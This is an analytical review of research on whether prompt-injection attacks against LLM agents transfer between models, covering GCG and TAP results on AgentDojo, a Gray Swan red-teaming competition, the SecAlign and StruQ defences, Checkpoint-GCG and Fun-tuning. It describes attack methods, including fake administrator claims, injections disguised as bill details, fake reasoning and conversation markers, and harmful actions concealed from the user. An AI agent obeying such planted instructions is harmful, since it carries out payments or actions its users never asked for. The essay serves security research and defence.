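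Hofer (2025), in *Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents*, the master's thesis from which the paper grew, attributes the strong performance of universal GCG on Qwen3-4B to a particularly effective string from one of the four searches. One universal string in the thesis succeeded 53.3% of the time, while the average for universal GCG was 25.2%. If both figures cover the same 80 pairs, the other three strings averaged about 16%. The higher retention of universal strings within the Qwen family could therefore be due to a single string, so it is too early to conclude that tuning on many tasks makes attacks transfer better between models.

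### What changes at the family boundary

Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training, rather than size alone, are the main barrier to transfer. As support, they cite a red-teaming competition in which 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model failed on every closed model. But model families differ in several ways at once, and the paper's experiment does not separate the effects of these differences.

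One of these is shared training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained their small models, including the 4B, by distillation from a larger "teacher" model. They first trained each small model on the teacher's answers. The small model then generated its own answers, and the developers adjusted it until its next-token probabilities were close to the teacher's. The teacher was either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, both targets in the transfer test.

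An attack tuned on Qwen3-4B may therefore work on these two models because Qwen3-4B is partly a copy of them. Zou and colleagues proposed the same explanation in 2023 for the transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5. If this is correct, the results for the Qwen family are close to a best case, and attacks should transfer less well between models that share only an architecture and a tokeniser. However, the paper identifies the surrogate only as Qwen3-4B Instruct, and a later release of that model could have been trained differently.

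The tokeniser may also hinder transfer, since a model from another family may split the planted text differently. Even on the surrogate, a string can be tokenised differently once it sits inside a longer prompt. The search discarded candidate strings whose tokens changed in this way, an average of 8.6% per step. Hofer had expected this filter to matter more, but found that small shifts in token boundaries had little effect on success. This is mild evidence against the tokeniser as the main barrier, although moving to another company's tokeniser changes far more than a few boundaries.

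The effect of defences is the hardest to separate from that of model family. All four models outside the Qwen family are proprietary, and their developers may have trained them to ignore instructions in tool output. An open model from another family would be the obvious control. Hofer and colleagues already had Google's Gemma3-4B running in AgentDojo, because they had tuned GCG strings on it, but they do not report trying the Qwen strings there. Success on Gemma would have suggested that the proprietary models' defences stopped the attack, while failure would have suggested that the difference in family did. In his thesis, Hofer ran the less informative reverse test, trying strings tuned on Gemma against GPT-5, and those also worked less than 2% of the time.

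The results on Gemini 2.5 Flash are the best evidence that strong defences don't fully explain the low transfer rates. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates injections to test defences, attacked an undefended agent running on this model in AgentDojo's banking setting. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user's request left the choice of action most open, and 23.2% and 13.9% of the time for the two more tightly specified kinds of request. Single-task strings from Qwen3-4B succeeded only 1.9% of the time on the same model. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different attacks and different selections of tasks, and banking is one of AgentDojo's easier settings to attack. Still, such a low transfer rate on a model with weak resistance suggests that something in the strings was specific to Qwen.

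The universal rate of 7.7% on Gemini is harder to interpret. It amounts to about 37 successes in 480 runs, and all of them could come from one of the four strings. Hofer and colleagues suggest that Gemini may share more exploitable structure with Qwen than the other frontier models do. Gemini might also be more likely than GPT-5 or Claude to obey the plain instruction in the middle. Neither explanation can be ruled out without testing that instruction alone on the same 20 pairs.

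### Attacking GPT-5 directly

GPT-5 is hard to hijack even when an attacker can tune injections against it. When Hofer and colleagues ran universal TAP directly on GPT-5, 4.7% of attempts worked, though at least one attempt succeeded on 30% of the task pairs. The GCG strings tuned on open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time across the full 80 pairs.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall is due to transfer. On Qwen3-4B, universal GCG was about half as successful as universal TAP. If the same ratio held on GPT-5, a GCG attack tuned directly on that model would succeed about 2.5% of the time:

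$$4.7\% \times \frac{24.1}{45.2} \approx 2.5\%$$

Nobody outside OpenAI can run that attack, and the ratio might well differ on a stronger model. But if the ratio is roughly correct, GPT-5's general resistance cuts the success rate about tenfold, from 24.1% to 2.5%, and the use of a surrogate cuts it further, to under 1%. The GPT-5 result is therefore mainly evidence that GPT-5 is robust, and only secondarily evidence that attacks fail to transfer.

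GPT-5's robustness also depends on the attacker model. When the team replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacker, the success rate of universal TAP fell from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5 and from 45.2% to 10.7% on Qwen3-4B. Single-task TAP depended less on the attacker, falling from 4.5% to 2.8% on GPT-5 and from 44.6% to 36.6% on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5-mini did worse partly because it refused more often to write an injection. It sometimes wrote text in the required format that warned the target about the attack.

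In September 2026, *Climbing the Hill* reported that stronger attacker models, trained directly against two GPT-5.6 models, succeeded in all four AgentDojo settings. The 4.7% therefore reflects only one search method with one budget, and GPT-5 may be considerably more vulnerable to a direct attack than that figure suggests.

Direct attacks are also easy to notice. TAP usually found a working injection for Qwen3-4B early and stopped, but on GPT-5 it nearly always used its whole search budget. Hofer describes one universal search against GPT-5 that took 5.2 hours and still produced an injection that failed. It used 7,665 requests, including those to the attacker and evaluator models. An attacker who could run the same search on a private copy of Qwen3-4B would avoid that exposure, so the failure of transfer matters for defenders.

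According to the paper's abstract, attacks optimised on smaller open models do not transfer to frontier models like GPT-5. The experiment supports this only for GCG. The TAP injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B were stronger and written in ordinary language, but the team did not replay them on GPT-5. In jailbreak tests by Huang and colleagues, readable AutoDAN prompts transferred to GPT-4o far better than GCG suffixes from the same surrogate. The most important question the experiment leaves open is whether TAP's injections transfer through their meaning and format, as Hofer suggests they might.

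### Was GCG a fair test?

GCG performed poorly even on the surrogate, so it may not be representative of optimised attacks in general. To measure the gradient's contribution, Hofer and colleagues tested a version that proposed token replacements at random, then measured the loss for each and kept the best, as GCG does after its gradient step. On Qwen3-4B in the Slack and workspace settings, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the standard version about 25%. With four searches per pair, the random version compromised about 67% of pairs at least once, compared with 50% for the standard version.

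The random version's lead may be noise, but the gradient gave no visible advantage, and the two versions' loss curves were almost identical. Hofer and colleagues' explanation is that a small change in one token can alter the loss abruptly, so the gradient is a poor guide to which replacement will help. The random search still needs the probability that the surrogate assigns to the target sentence, which the text of an answer doesn't provide.

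Most searches also stopped far from a good solution. Hofer sorted 816 GCG runs on Qwen and Gemma by their final loss, where a lower loss means the surrogate is more likely to produce the intended sentence. The 630 runs that ended above 4 had a success rate of 17.1%, compared with 44.4% for the nine that ended below 1. One string worked in every trial despite a final loss of 27, and Hofer suggests that the plain statement of the goal may have been enough.

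Selecting strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B only partly corrects for this. It removes complete failures but keeps strings that worked because Qwen3-4B followed the plain instruction. Those strings contain little optimisation that could transfer. If they worked on other Qwen models but failed on GPT-5, that would show only that the two families differ in how readily they follow a planted instruction.

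It is unclear whether better convergence would help an attacker. A string with a lower loss might exploit a weakness that many models share, or it might fit Qwen3-4B more closely and transfer worse. In the 2023 jailbreak experiment, transfer peaked about halfway through the search and then declined. Hofer and colleagues do not report how transfer changed over their 800 steps. They acknowledge that they used only one surrogate in the transfer test and that tuning on several at once might raise transfer rates across model families.

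The experiment is best read as a test of one attack, which places short strings of mostly unreadable tokens around a blunt instruction and tunes them on one small model with a modest budget. For that attack, there is a real barrier to transfer from Qwen to the frontier models of 2025. GCG's failure does not show that the barrier would also stop a method that searches more effectively or writes in ordinary language.

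### Overriding the user's task and blending into it

TAP's injections are readable, so Hofer and colleagues could examine why some worked on Qwen3-4B and others on GPT-5. They distinguish two strategies, overriding the user's task and blending in with it. To override the task, the attacker tells the agent to abandon it, typically by claiming to be an administrator or pretending that the earlier conversation has ended. To blend in, the attacker makes the injected action look like part of the task. The injected text may resemble a document the user would expect the agent to handle, or present the action as a step the agent must complete before it can continue.

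Overriding attacks were highly effective on Qwen3-4B, where a generic one often worked after TAP had evaluated only one or two candidates. GPT-5 tended to ignore such attacks and carry on with the user's request. The attacks that succeeded on it did so by looking like part of the user's task. In one banking example, the injection was written as payment details on a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. GPT-5 flagged the account number as unusual and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan.

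This contrast suggests why attacks optimised on a weak surrogate might not transfer. TAP stops once it finds an injection that works. On Qwen3-4B, a crude claim of authority is enough, so the search can end before it produces anything subtler. The resulting text exploits a weakness that GPT-5 mostly lacks. On a more resistant surrogate, the crude version would fail and the search would continue, which fits the finding in *It's a TRAP!* that injections effective against GPT-5 also worked on most weaker models.

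The design of the GCG attack creates a similar mismatch. The search can change only the tokens on either side of the attacker's goal, which stays a direct instruction. This leaves little room to invent a plausible bill or a convincing prerequisite, so the attack mostly has to get the agent to obey a command unrelated to the user's request. If GPT-5 resists such commands in general, the strings would fail whatever its tokeniser or architecture.

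The evidence for this explanation is qualitative. Hofer and colleagues describe examples but do not count how many successful and failed attacks used each strategy, and the strategies overlap. One successful injection against GPT-5 in Hofer's thesis blended in by imitating a technical message that an agent might well encounter on the web, but it also claimed to contain special instructions for automated agents. Hofer notes that successful and failed universal attacks on GPT-5 used similar techniques, and takes this as a sign that the model's defences may matter more than the injection's structure.

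An injection that blends into one task may not fit another, which could limit its transfer. On Qwen3-4B, Universal TAP kept most of its effectiveness in the travel setting, which was not used in the search. On GPT-5, the universal injections worked on new combinations of tasks within the settings used in the search but had a success rate of 0% in travel. This would be expected if attacks on GPT-5 depend on the details of a setting, but there were few successes to begin with, as the overall rate was only 4.7%.

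### When GPT-5 asks a question

GPT-5 often responded to an injection by asking for more details before acting, even when the injection included instructions to ask nothing and fill in any gaps itself. AgentDojo scores only the final state, so a run that ends with a question counts as a failed attack. Hofer points out that in some of these runs the injection had technically succeeded, because GPT-5 had accepted the attacker's instruction and was asking how to carry it out.

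The scores from TAP's evaluator model give a rough idea of how many attacks got partway. The evaluator, GPT-5-mini, rated each injection on the agent's first response and gave credit for progress towards the attacker's goal. In the thesis, it judged 49 of 320 single-task injections against GPT-5 to be successful, but only 14 of those achieved the goal. The other 35 may include cases where the agent asked a clarifying question, made a mistake or abandoned the attacker's task later, as well as cases where the evaluator was wrong. On Qwen3-4B, too, only about half of the injections it judged successful achieved the goal.

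A question is still a useful defence, because it gives the user a chance to stop an unexpected payment or email. But it only works if someone reads it and recognises that something is wrong. An unattended agent might receive an automatic approval, and a hurried user might confirm a payment that appears to belong to a bill. AgentDojo's tests include no user who could reply, so the failed attacks on GPT-5 include both those that had no effect on the model and those that a single "yes" might have completed.

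## Human-written injections replayed across 15 models

The test on Qwen3-4B did not show whether readable injections also fail to transfer from a weak model to a robust one. The best evidence on this comes from handwritten attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two more. The results show how often wording that works on one model also works on another, but they don't measure how well GCG or TAP searches for attacks.

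Whether an attack transferred depended mostly on which model it had first worked on. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B had a 0% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates between 44% and 81% on every other model. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. But most of this asymmetry would appear even if all the attacks exploited the same weakness and some were stronger than others.

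### How the competition worked

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition for three weeks in late 2025. Of its 41 scenarios, 18 used tool-calling agents, 15 used coding agents and eight used agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In each, the agent was partway through a task, and the participant controlled one passage the agent was about to read. Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

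Most scenarios had two conditions for a successful attack. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it from the user. AgentDojo has no concealment condition. This condition accounts for part of Opus 4.5's lead, because only 24% of its harmful actions were also concealed, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack success rate of 0.5% on Opus 4.5 therefore implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, while the 8.5% rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro implies roughly 16%.

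Attacks in the competition succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro and least often against Opus 4.5. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. The other four scenarios were part of a pilot round.

### The replays

The replay set included up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so vulnerable models contributed far more attacks than robust ones.

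| Target model (replay published March 2026) | Success rate over the replay set (%) | Attacks in the set that came from this model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53 | 276 |
| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | 51 | 315 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 344 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 35 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 30 | 211 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 | 44 |

Even the 2.5% success rate overstates transfer to Opus 4.5, because it includes replays of attacks taken from Opus 4.5 itself. The rate amounts to about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks taken from Opus 4.5 worked on it again, so at most 45 of the 2,635 attacks from other models succeeded, or 1.7%. At least 18 of those 45 were attacks taken from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks from the remaining 11 models therefore worked on Opus 4.5 about 1% of the time.

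Dziemian and colleagues also broke the results down by source and target model in a transfer matrix. Attacks from Sonnet 4.5 worked on other models 12% to 69% of the time, and were the only transferred attacks to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5. Attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other target, but only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5. Attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B worked 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over between models in an earlier Gray Swan competition. That range does not show how much the rate depends on which model is the source and which is the target.

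So although unreadable tokens may make transfer harder, a readable attack that works on a weak model can also fail against a robust one, much as GCG's strings from Qwen3-4B did.

The 95 published attacks that Hofer and colleagues cite don't show that there is a barrier between model families, because any set chosen the way these were would fail completely on closed models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) explains that all 95 had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, and that Gray Swan considered them safe to publish because they had failed on every closed model. If Gray Swan published every Qwen attack that qualified, the other 181 in the replay set each worked on at least one closed model. That would not be surprising, since Nova 1 Premier and Gemini 2.5 Pro are closed models and were nearly as easy to attack as Qwen3 VL 235B.

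### A large model can be a weak source

Attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B still failed on Opus 4.5, even though Qwen3 VL 235B has almost sixty times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. An attacker therefore gains little by replacing a small surrogate with a large one that is also easy to hijack. This result suggests choosing surrogates for their resistance to attack, whereas *ContextualJailbreak* recommends larger open-weight models.

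*CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, includes a small test in the opposite direction. It used the 95 published attacks on Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and much smaller relative of the model they had come from. The paper excludes one scenario because harmless text produced the same tool call as the attack. In the remaining 88 cases, the small model called the tool the attacker wanted only six times. The measure is crude because it leaves out concealment and any harmful action after the first response. Qwen3.5-4B may also have had better safety training. Still, the result suggests that small models are not always easier to hijack.

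Capability also predicted little about vulnerability. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's vulnerability with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was weakly negative ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$), so more capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively.

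With 13 models, however, the data can't rule out a substantial relationship. A standard 95% confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29. Within the Claude family, the success rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3% on Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and less vulnerable than Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. This fits their data, but they did not vary training while holding other factors constant.

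### How much selection explains

Imagine 1,000 attacks, each with a single strength, and three models, each with a single threshold. An attack works on a model if its strength exceeds the model's threshold. Suppose the strongest 50 attacks work on the weak model, the strongest 20 on the middle one and the strongest five on the robust one. The replay rates would then be as follows.

| Source of the attacks (hypothetical) | On the weak model (%) | On the middle model (%) | On the robust model (%) |
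|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (50 attacks) | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Middle model (20 attacks) | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Robust model (5 attacks) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All five attacks from the robust model work on the weak one, but only a tenth of the attacks from the weak model work on the robust one. The example also reproduces the gradient that Dziemian and colleagues found across their matrix, in which attacks from more robust models succeed more often against a given target. Yet the five strongest attacks are just the ones that succeeded against the robust model, and they exploit no special weakness.

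If $p$ is the share of all attacks that work on a model, the example implies:

$$P(\text{works on target} \mid \text{worked on source}) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}}}\right)$$

Using the competition's success rates for $p$ gives rough predictions for some cells of the real matrix. For attacks from Haiku 4.5 on Opus 4.5, for example, the prediction is 0.5/1.3, or 38%. The predictions for attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B are minimums, because the success rate on that model was no higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%.

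| Source → target | Predicted from thresholds alone (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 → every other model | 100 | 44–81 |
| Each Claude or GPT model → itself | 100 | 50 or more |
| Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.5 | 50 | 12 or more |
| Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.5 | 38 | 10 or less |
| Qwen3 VL 235B → Sonnet 4.5 | 12 or more | 1 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B → Opus 4.5 | 6 or more | 0 |

Attacks sometimes failed when replayed on the model they came from. Chance differences between runs can explain this, but strict thresholds can't. Chance may also explain much of the Opus row. But if models differ only in how high their thresholds are, an attack should work at least as often on a weaker model as on Opus 4.5 itself. The lowest rate in the range, 44%, looks too low for that, although with 44 attacks the standard error is at least seven percentage points.

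The attacks from Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 VL 235B fit the example even less well. Even if half of the predicted successes failed on replay, at least 16 of the 276 Qwen attacks should have worked on Sonnet 4.5 and about eight on Opus 4.5. Only about three worked on Sonnet 4.5 and at most one on Opus 4.5, where the reported rate of 0% could be a single success rounded down. Transfer from weak models to robust ones was therefore even rarer than the thresholds imply.

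One likely reason is that people stop improving an attack once it works, as TAP does on Qwen3-4B, so few attacks on a weak model will be much stronger than necessary. This agrees with Dziemian and colleagues' explanation that many attacks on vulnerable models rely on simple strategies, but it doesn't require the other half of their explanation, that attacks on robust models exploit something deeper.

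The choice of scenarios may matter just as much. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the main scenarios, and so in at most 17 of the full 41. With at most nine attacks per scenario, those 17 can account for no more than 153 of the 276 attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, so at least 123 come from scenarios in which nobody broke Opus 4.5. The 44 Opus attacks come only from scenarios in which someone did, and these may be easier on every model. The matrix pools all scenarios, so it can't distinguish strong attacks from easy scenarios. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would be a better test.

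A single threshold per model is too simple. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest target in the competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier were easier in the replays. Competition attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use and 8.9% in tool use, while most other models were more vulnerable in tool use. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports larger reversals when attackers had several turns instead of one. The success rate rose from 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro but fell by 35 percentage points on Nova Lite. Models have different weak points, which would also help explain why some attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 failed on weaker models.

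### Is there evidence of a deeper weakness?

Dziemian and colleagues also describe what they call universal attacks. The largest group contains 63 successful attacks built on one template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that many models share a weakness. But the team looked for such groups only among successful attacks, so the count doesn't show how often the template failed. A single participant wrote all 63, and editing a template for each scenario is easier than making one fixed string work everywhere.

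The team used language models to label the strategies in each attempt. Fake reasoning, written to look like the agent's own thoughts, was among the most successful strategies against GPT models, Claude models and open-weight models alike. This is weak evidence against the idea that attacks on robust models exploit a different kind of weakness, since such attacks might be expected to use different strategies. However, each attempt carried about four labels on average, so it is hard to tell how much any one strategy contributed.

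The most successful strategies in the replays imitated the structure of a conversation, using fake markers between its parts, invented user messages or written-out tool calls. Each had a success rate of around 30%. Ye and colleagues' account of role confusion would predict that such imitation works on many models, because they all have to infer who wrote a passage. Fake reasoning did slightly worse, at 27%, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may expect their reasoning in different formats. If so, an injection that exploits a general weakness may still need wording that fits a particular model.

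### How far to trust the replay rates

The 44% to 81% range for Opus attacks is probably too high to estimate what an attacker could expect after tuning on Opus 4.5 alone. Participants could refine an attack on an easier model before trying it on a harder one, in which case replaying it on the easier model partly repeats an earlier success. The team removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so the same string could also count as an attack from several source models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

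Dziemian writes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can likely crack all the others. This overstates what a single string can do, since the Opus attacks failed more often than they worked on at least one model. The claim is more plausible for an attacker who can try several such strings.

The organisers also switched off extended reasoning for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking and Haiku 4.5, and asked developers to turn off external filters. Attacks worked less often on Kimi K2 Thinking (30%) than on the version without reasoning (35%), even though the replay set included 211 attacks that had already worked on the thinking version. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that reasoning cut the success rate on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5% in Cisco's multi-turn tests. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5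 might therefore have been harder to hijack in normal use, but the competition didn't test this.

The team replayed each attack only once per model. Some attacks that failed against a robust target might have worked on a second or third attempt, so its low success rate could be misleading. An attack that succeeded on its source model by luck would also make transfer look worse than it is. These errors affect the averages less than the results for individual attacks, including the 95 published ones.

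Gray Swan had partners with an interest in the results. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's authors. Gray Swan did hide the models' names from participants, and each model faced a similar number of people. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the same asymmetry, but it isn't an independent confirmation because CAISI helped analyse the same data.

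### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Results from its benchmarks now cover much newer models, but the attack success rates below are broken down only by target model, not by the model the attacks came from, so they can't show whether the transfer matrix would look the same today.

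Within a model family, the most capable version again had the lowest attack success rate. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates within 15 attempts from July 2026. The rate was 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, compared with 30.4% on GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% on GPT-5.6 Luna. On Claude Opus 5 it was 2.0%. The differences between developers were again larger than capability alone would suggest.

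A model that human attackers rarely break is not necessarily safe from automated attacks. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, and ran it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives 13% for people. GPT-Red could refine its attacks against the target itself, so its success rate measures GPT-5.1's vulnerability, not transfer.

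In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model safety that includes a test of indirect prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. About a year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the competition. A developer's models can apparently move between the extremes of the ranking within a few generations, so knowing a model's family does little to predict which attacks will transfer to the next release.

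## Transfer between close relatives: defended Llama models and the Gemini series

The AgentDojo experiment could not separate the effect of model family from that of developers' defences. An experiment on open models with nearly the same defence separates these effects better. An injection tuned on one defended Llama model worked 63.9% of the time on a newer one, while injections tuned on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on it. A close relative can be a good surrogate even for a defended target, but it is hard for an attacker to find one that close to a proprietary model.

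### How StruQ and SecAlign work

StruQ and SecAlign are defences that fine-tune a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in outside data. StruQ separates the user's request from the data with delimiters, then trains the model on examples where the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses preference optimisation to train the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over an answer to the injected instruction. Meta has released Llama models trained with SecAlign++, an improved version of SecAlign.

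Neither StruQ nor SecAlign comes with a formal guarantee, so their developers tested them with attacks and reported that GCG almost never broke SecAlign. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, found that the original test code tuned each injection under one prompt template and tried it under another. When they repeated the tests on a Mistral model, GCG's success rate rose from the reported 15% to 88% with StruQ, and from 1% to 18% with SecAlign. They think the mismatched templates probably explain the difference. If so, changing the formatting around an injection can defeat most GCG attacks even on the same model.

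### Checkpoint-GCG

Yang and colleagues also built a stronger attack, Checkpoint-GCG, for developers to use before they release a defended model. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, and developers can save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The early checkpoints are still easy to hijack. Checkpoint-GCG tunes a suffix on an early checkpoint, uses the result as the starting point for the next, and continues until it reaches the finished model. If $s^{*}_{c_i}$ is the suffix found on checkpoint $c_i$ and $s^{(0)}_{c_{i+1}}$ is the starting point on the next, then

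$$s^{(0)}_{c_{i+1}} = s^{*}_{c_i}$$

Each handover is a small transfer test between two nearly identical models. The suffix often loses some of its effect on the next checkpoint, and a few more steps of GCG restore it. This is harder when the checkpoints are further apart. On a Llama-3-8B model with SecAlign, the attack succeeded on all 20 test prompts when it passed through 102 checkpoints, but on only four when it passed through five. A search through 19 evenly spaced checkpoints succeeded on 13 prompts despite taking more steps in total than the search through 102, so the extra steps did not make up for the wider gaps.

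The task was much simpler than AgentDojo's because the model did not have to call tools or carry out several steps. It received an ordinary request with some accompanying data, which contained an instruction to print a particular word. The attack succeeded if the answer began with that word.

The table shows the results for SecAlign, with plain GCG given as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG. The single-prompt rates cover 50 prompts, each with its own suffix. The universal attack used one suffix, tuned on ten prompts and tested on 198 others.

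| Model with SecAlign (success rate in %, 2025) | GCG, single prompt | Checkpoint-GCG, single prompt | GCG, universal | Checkpoint-GCG, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 88 | 0 | 75.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 96 | 3.0 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32 | 84 | 3.5 | 78.3 |

The 96% rate depends on the attacker having the checkpoints, which developers do not normally publish. But an attacker who can download both the original model and its defended version can approximate the checkpoints by blending the two sets of weights in different proportions. With 51 such blends, the attack succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts against the defended Llama model. An attacker can also create real checkpoints by applying the openly available SecAlign to their own model.

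Some universal suffixes generalised to unfamiliar inputs better than others. On 500 prompts from a second dataset, the Mistral and Qwen suffixes did about as well as before, but the Llama suffix's success rate dropped from 75.3% to 40.0%. Lengthening the Llama suffix from 20 tokens to 30 cut its success rate on unseen prompts of the original kind from 75.3% to 45.5%, although the longer version still worked on all ten tuning prompts. A more flexible attack can apparently overfit its tuning prompts, much as the 2023 jailbreak suffixes seemed to overfit their surrogates.

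### From one defended Llama model to the next

Yang and colleagues tested transfer by applying the universal suffix from their defended Llama-3-8B to Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model that Meta had recently released and that they had not used for tuning. The suffix worked 63.9% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.2% to 70.2%), about 85% of its 75.3% success rate on the surrogate.

The paper's confidence interval fits 133 successes on 208 prompts, which would include the ten used for tuning. Even if the attack succeeded on all ten, excluding them would lower the rate only to about 62%. The injected instruction was also the same on both models, so the suffix was tested on a new model but not with a new goal.

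The suffix was also a good starting point for further tuning. After five more steps of GCG on Meta's model, it worked on 78.3% of unseen prompts, while plain GCG still had a 0% success rate on the same model after 5,000 steps. An attacker with a good surrogate therefore needs very little access to the target's weights to improve the attack.

Yang and colleagues say in one passage that the target's base model and defence differ from the surrogate's, and in another that both are similar. The second description is more accurate. The target's base model was Llama-3.1-8B, the successor to Llama-3-8B, with the same number of parameters and the same tokeniser. Its defence, SecAlign++, was a refinement of the surrogate's. Meta had trained the target separately, so its weights were different, but the surrogate was about as close as an attacker could get without a copy of the target itself.

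### The same defence in another family

Suffixes tuned on the Mistral and Qwen models had a 0% success rate on Meta's model, even though they worked on 89.9% and 78.3% of unseen prompts, respectively, on the models they were tuned on. Plain GCG's suffix also failed to transfer, but that result is uninformative about transfer because the suffix failed on the model it was tuned on too.

The Mistral result is the most useful for comparing explanations. The Mistral surrogate had the same defence as the Llama surrogate and was almost the same size, yet its suffix did not transfer. Neither a difference in size nor a proprietary company's secret defences can explain this. Some other difference between the families must be responsible, such as the tokeniser, chat template, architecture or original training data, but the experiment doesn't show which.

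However, the evidence from each family is thin, because the result for each surrogate comes from one universal suffix. In the jailbreak tests by Huang and colleagues, only a small share of suffixes transferred widely. The zeros show that a typical suffix from another family fails, but a search through 50 suffixes from Mistral might have found one that worked on the Llama model.

Meta's model is also open, so an attacker could have tuned injections on it directly. The result matters more for companies that take an open model, defend it and run it privately. An attacker who guesses the base model could apply a similar defence to a public copy and use that as the surrogate. No public copy of GPT-5 or Claude is available for this.

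### Fun-tuning: a signal from the target itself

An attacker without a good surrogate can look for information about the target instead. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) got this information from Google's fine-tuning service, which let customers train Gemini models on their own examples. The service reported a training loss, a measure of how far the model was from giving the desired answer. The team requested training so slight that the model barely changed, so the reported loss roughly indicated how likely the existing model was to produce the attacker's chosen answer.

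This is nearly the same quantity that GCG minimises, but it comes without gradients. The attack proposed random token replacements, compared their losses and kept the best. The signal was noisy for short answers. When the team compared ten slightly different prompts, the one with the lowest reported loss was usually among the best few but not always the best.

Labunets and colleagues tested the attack on 40 handwritten injections from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark from Meta. The injections were embedded in documents such as web pages and code, and were meant to make the model give a false answer or send the user to a phishing site. The attack added 20 tuned tokens before each injection and 20 after it. GPT-4o judged the answers, and an answer that alerted the user to the injected instruction counted as a failed attack.

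Fun-tuning's attack success rate was 65.3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 82.0% on Gemini 1.0 Pro, compared with 27.5% and 42.5% for the untuned injections. Google had earlier reported rates of 0% to 9% for a genetic algorithm that used 15 million queries and internal access to Gemini 1.5, but that algorithm searched for universal attacks that would leak sensitive information. Fun-tuning's task was easier because it tuned each injection for one known prompt.

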